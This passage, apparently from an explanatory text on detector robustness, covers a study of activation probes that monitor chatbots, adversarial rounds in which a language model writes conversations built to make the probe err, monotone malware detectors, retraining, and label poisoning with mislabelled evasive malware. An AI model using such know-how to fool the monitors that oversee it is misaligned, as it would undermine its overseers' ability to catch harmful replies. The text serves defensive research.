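Rullo's results suggest that variety matters more than quantity, but they don't show how much variety a detector needs. Checkervarty (2026) measured this for activation probes, a type of detector that monitors chatbots, in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a conversation. The language model does not change, so a probe takes almost no compute to run and can learn from tens or hundreds of examples.

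The study trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each of these comes in several kinds. High-stakes conversations include clinical documents and requests to a program that can issue a tornado warning. Failures to follow an instruction include refusing a harmless request and contradicting a document the user supplied. Four language models wrote the training examples, and the probes were scored on 14 separate test sets, one for each kind.

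Probes for instruction failures needed far more examples than the others. This may be because each kind of instruction failure is harder to learn, or because the kinds have so little in common that examples of one do not help with the rest. To distinguish between these explanations, Checkervarty trained probes for each kind on examples of that kind only, on the whole mixture, and on the mixture without that kind. The table gives the number of examples each probe needed to reach half of its eventual improvement.

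| What the probe recognises | Kinds | Examples needed, own kind only | Examples needed, mixture | Improvement that remains without the own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 4 | 7 | 8 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 7 | 18 | 90% |
| Instruction followed | 6 | 11 | 117 | 67% |

Learning a single kind takes about the same number of examples in every row, so difficulty explains little. The differences are large only in the mixture. On a logarithmic scale, the instruction probes exceed the average of the other two by 0.99 in the mixture column and by 0.21 in the own-kind column. Checkervarty attributes the remaining 0.78, or 79% of the 0.99 gap, to coverage. That share was 66% with real examples instead of generated ones.

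A developer can estimate the effect before collecting much data. She trains a probe on one kind and measures its ROC AUC on the others, which gives a number *T* between 0.5 (no better than chance) and 1 (perfect). With *K* kinds, the mixture should need about

1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

times as many examples as a single kind. For instructions, the real examples gave *T* = 0.59, so the rule predicts 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, and the measured value was 4.7. On generated examples the rule predicted 3.0 and the measured value was 6.3, so it is only a rough guide.

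The study also tested whether attacking the probes could improve them. In each of ten rounds, a language model wrote conversations designed to make the current probe err, and a second language model judged them. A program kept the errors that the judge was confident about and dropped those that were easy to recognise from their words alone. It paired each remaining error with an edited version that had the opposite label, so that the probe could not simply learn the topic, and then trained a new probe on everything collected so far.

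When the attacker and the judge also received a description of the kinds of example in the test, the average ROC AUC for instructions rose from 0.742 to 0.867 in ten rounds. For high-stakes situations it rose from 0.850 to 0.902, and for harmful replies it barely changed. Without the description, the high-stakes probes reached 0.887 after one round, then fell to 0.859 as later rounds added more errors. No version did better than the best set of 590 examples that a language model wrote, without any attack, from a prompt listing the kinds. Knowing which kinds to cover seems to have helped more than knowing where the probe currently failed.

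The study is one independent researcher's preprint on three tasks, and kinds carried over poorly in only one of them. The attack rounds tested only one probe design, which read the internal numbers of one language model. Still, the study helps explain results like those in the invented hate-filter example, where retraining on four groups repaired some left-out groups and not others. Where kinds carry over poorly, the firm needs examples of every kind, and more errors from the groups it already knows will not replace them.

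### Detectors whose score cannot fall

Instead of adding examples, a developer can require the detector to be monotone, so that adding a feature to a file can never lower the file's score. In a detector that adds up weighted features, this means no weight is negative.

The restriction guarantees, as retraining cannot, that a flagged file stays flagged if an attacker only adds features to it. If a file *x* scores at least the threshold θ and *z* is *x* with added features, then *f*(*z*) ≥ *f*(*x*) ≥ θ, whatever the attacker adds and however many queries they make. REPLICANT and APG only added features in the experiments above, so neither could have got a file past a monotone detector that had flagged the original.

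The drawback is that nothing in a file can count as evidence that it is harmless. In the earlier three-feature example, the harmless file contained everything in the harmful one and more, so any monotone detector that flags the harmful file must also flag the harmless one, whatever its weights or threshold. The developer has to accept the false alarm, accept the miss, or find a new feature that only the harmful file has. How often such pairs occur depends on the features, so developers have to measure the resulting errors for each detector.

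The features must also be ones that adding content to a file can only increase. A count of suspicious functions qualifies, but the share of suspicious code in a file does not, because an attacker can lower it by making the file larger.

The guarantee doesn't cover changes that remove or hide features. For example, the disguised code that won the 2020 malware contest got past a detector that included a monotone model. Cylance's developers restricted their detector differently, by removing the features that were easiest to tamper with. This loses whatever those features contributed to ordinary accuracy.

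### Retraining after release

A released detector needs new training data anyway, because malware and harmless software both change. McFadden and colleagues tested whether retraining on new data preserves the effect of adversarial training. In their simulation, the developer labelled the 400 new apps each month that the detector was least certain about, then retrained the detector. In the last row of the table, each update also included a round of adversarial training on the malware collected in that period.

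| Training | F1 over three years (AUT) | Evasion rate, white-box attacker | Evasion rate, label-only attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening, no updates | 0.267 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 0.498 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training before release only | 0.295 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training before release, then monthly updates | 0.479 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly updates with adversarial training | 0.490 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

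Ordinary updates kept the detector much more accurate on new apps but did almost nothing against evasion. They also undid part of the earlier hardening, raising the hardened detectors' evasion rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. A developer who tests for evasion only before the first release would not notice this. Adding altered malware to each update prevented most of the increase in evasion and barely lowered F1.

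The very low rates come from attackers who kept the policies they had in the detector's training period, while the detector changed every month. In the main test of adversarial training, the white-box search still got 9.9% of malware past the hardened detectors, so an attacker who keeps up with the updates would probably do better than 0.6%. The attacker also had the same changes available that were used in training, and the experiment with half the collection shows how much the results depend on this overlap.

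### When missed files return with the wrong label

Retraining helps only if the new examples have the right labels. Developers often take labels from other detectors because people cannot check every file. If one of those detectors misses an altered file, the file enters the training data labeled as harmless, and the retrained detector learns to pass similar files.

Košťál and Jureček simulated this with their collection of altered Windows malware. They added altered files to a detector's training data, making up 0.1% to 20% of the total, and labelled anywhere from none to all of them as harmless. They trained 99 detectors on each of their two collections and tested them on altered files kept out of training.

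On the collection sorted by malware family, the original detector let through 26.1% of the altered files. When mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data, the detector let through 92.8%. Its F1 on ordinary test files was 0.996 before and after, so the usual accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

With correct labels, the same files reduced evasion, as adversarial training should, and they still helped when 10% were mislabeled. When 20% or more were mislabeled, adding any amount of them increased evasion compared with adding none. For the collection sorted by type, the files still helped somewhat with up to about 30% mislabeled, but its original detector already let through 72.9% of the altered files.

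The size of the jump may be specific to the data. The family collection contains many similar files, and the detector trained on it recognised only 27.5% of the malware in the other collection. The test files also came from the same programs as the mislabelled ones, which makes it easy for the detector to repeat the error it learned from them. However, an attacker who keeps using one program would create similar conditions.

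A developer can guard against this by keeping a set of altered files whose labels people or sandbox runs have confirmed, and never training on it. If a new version passes more of these files as harmless than the last one, the developer should look for wrong labels among the training files added since, starting with those the old version passed.
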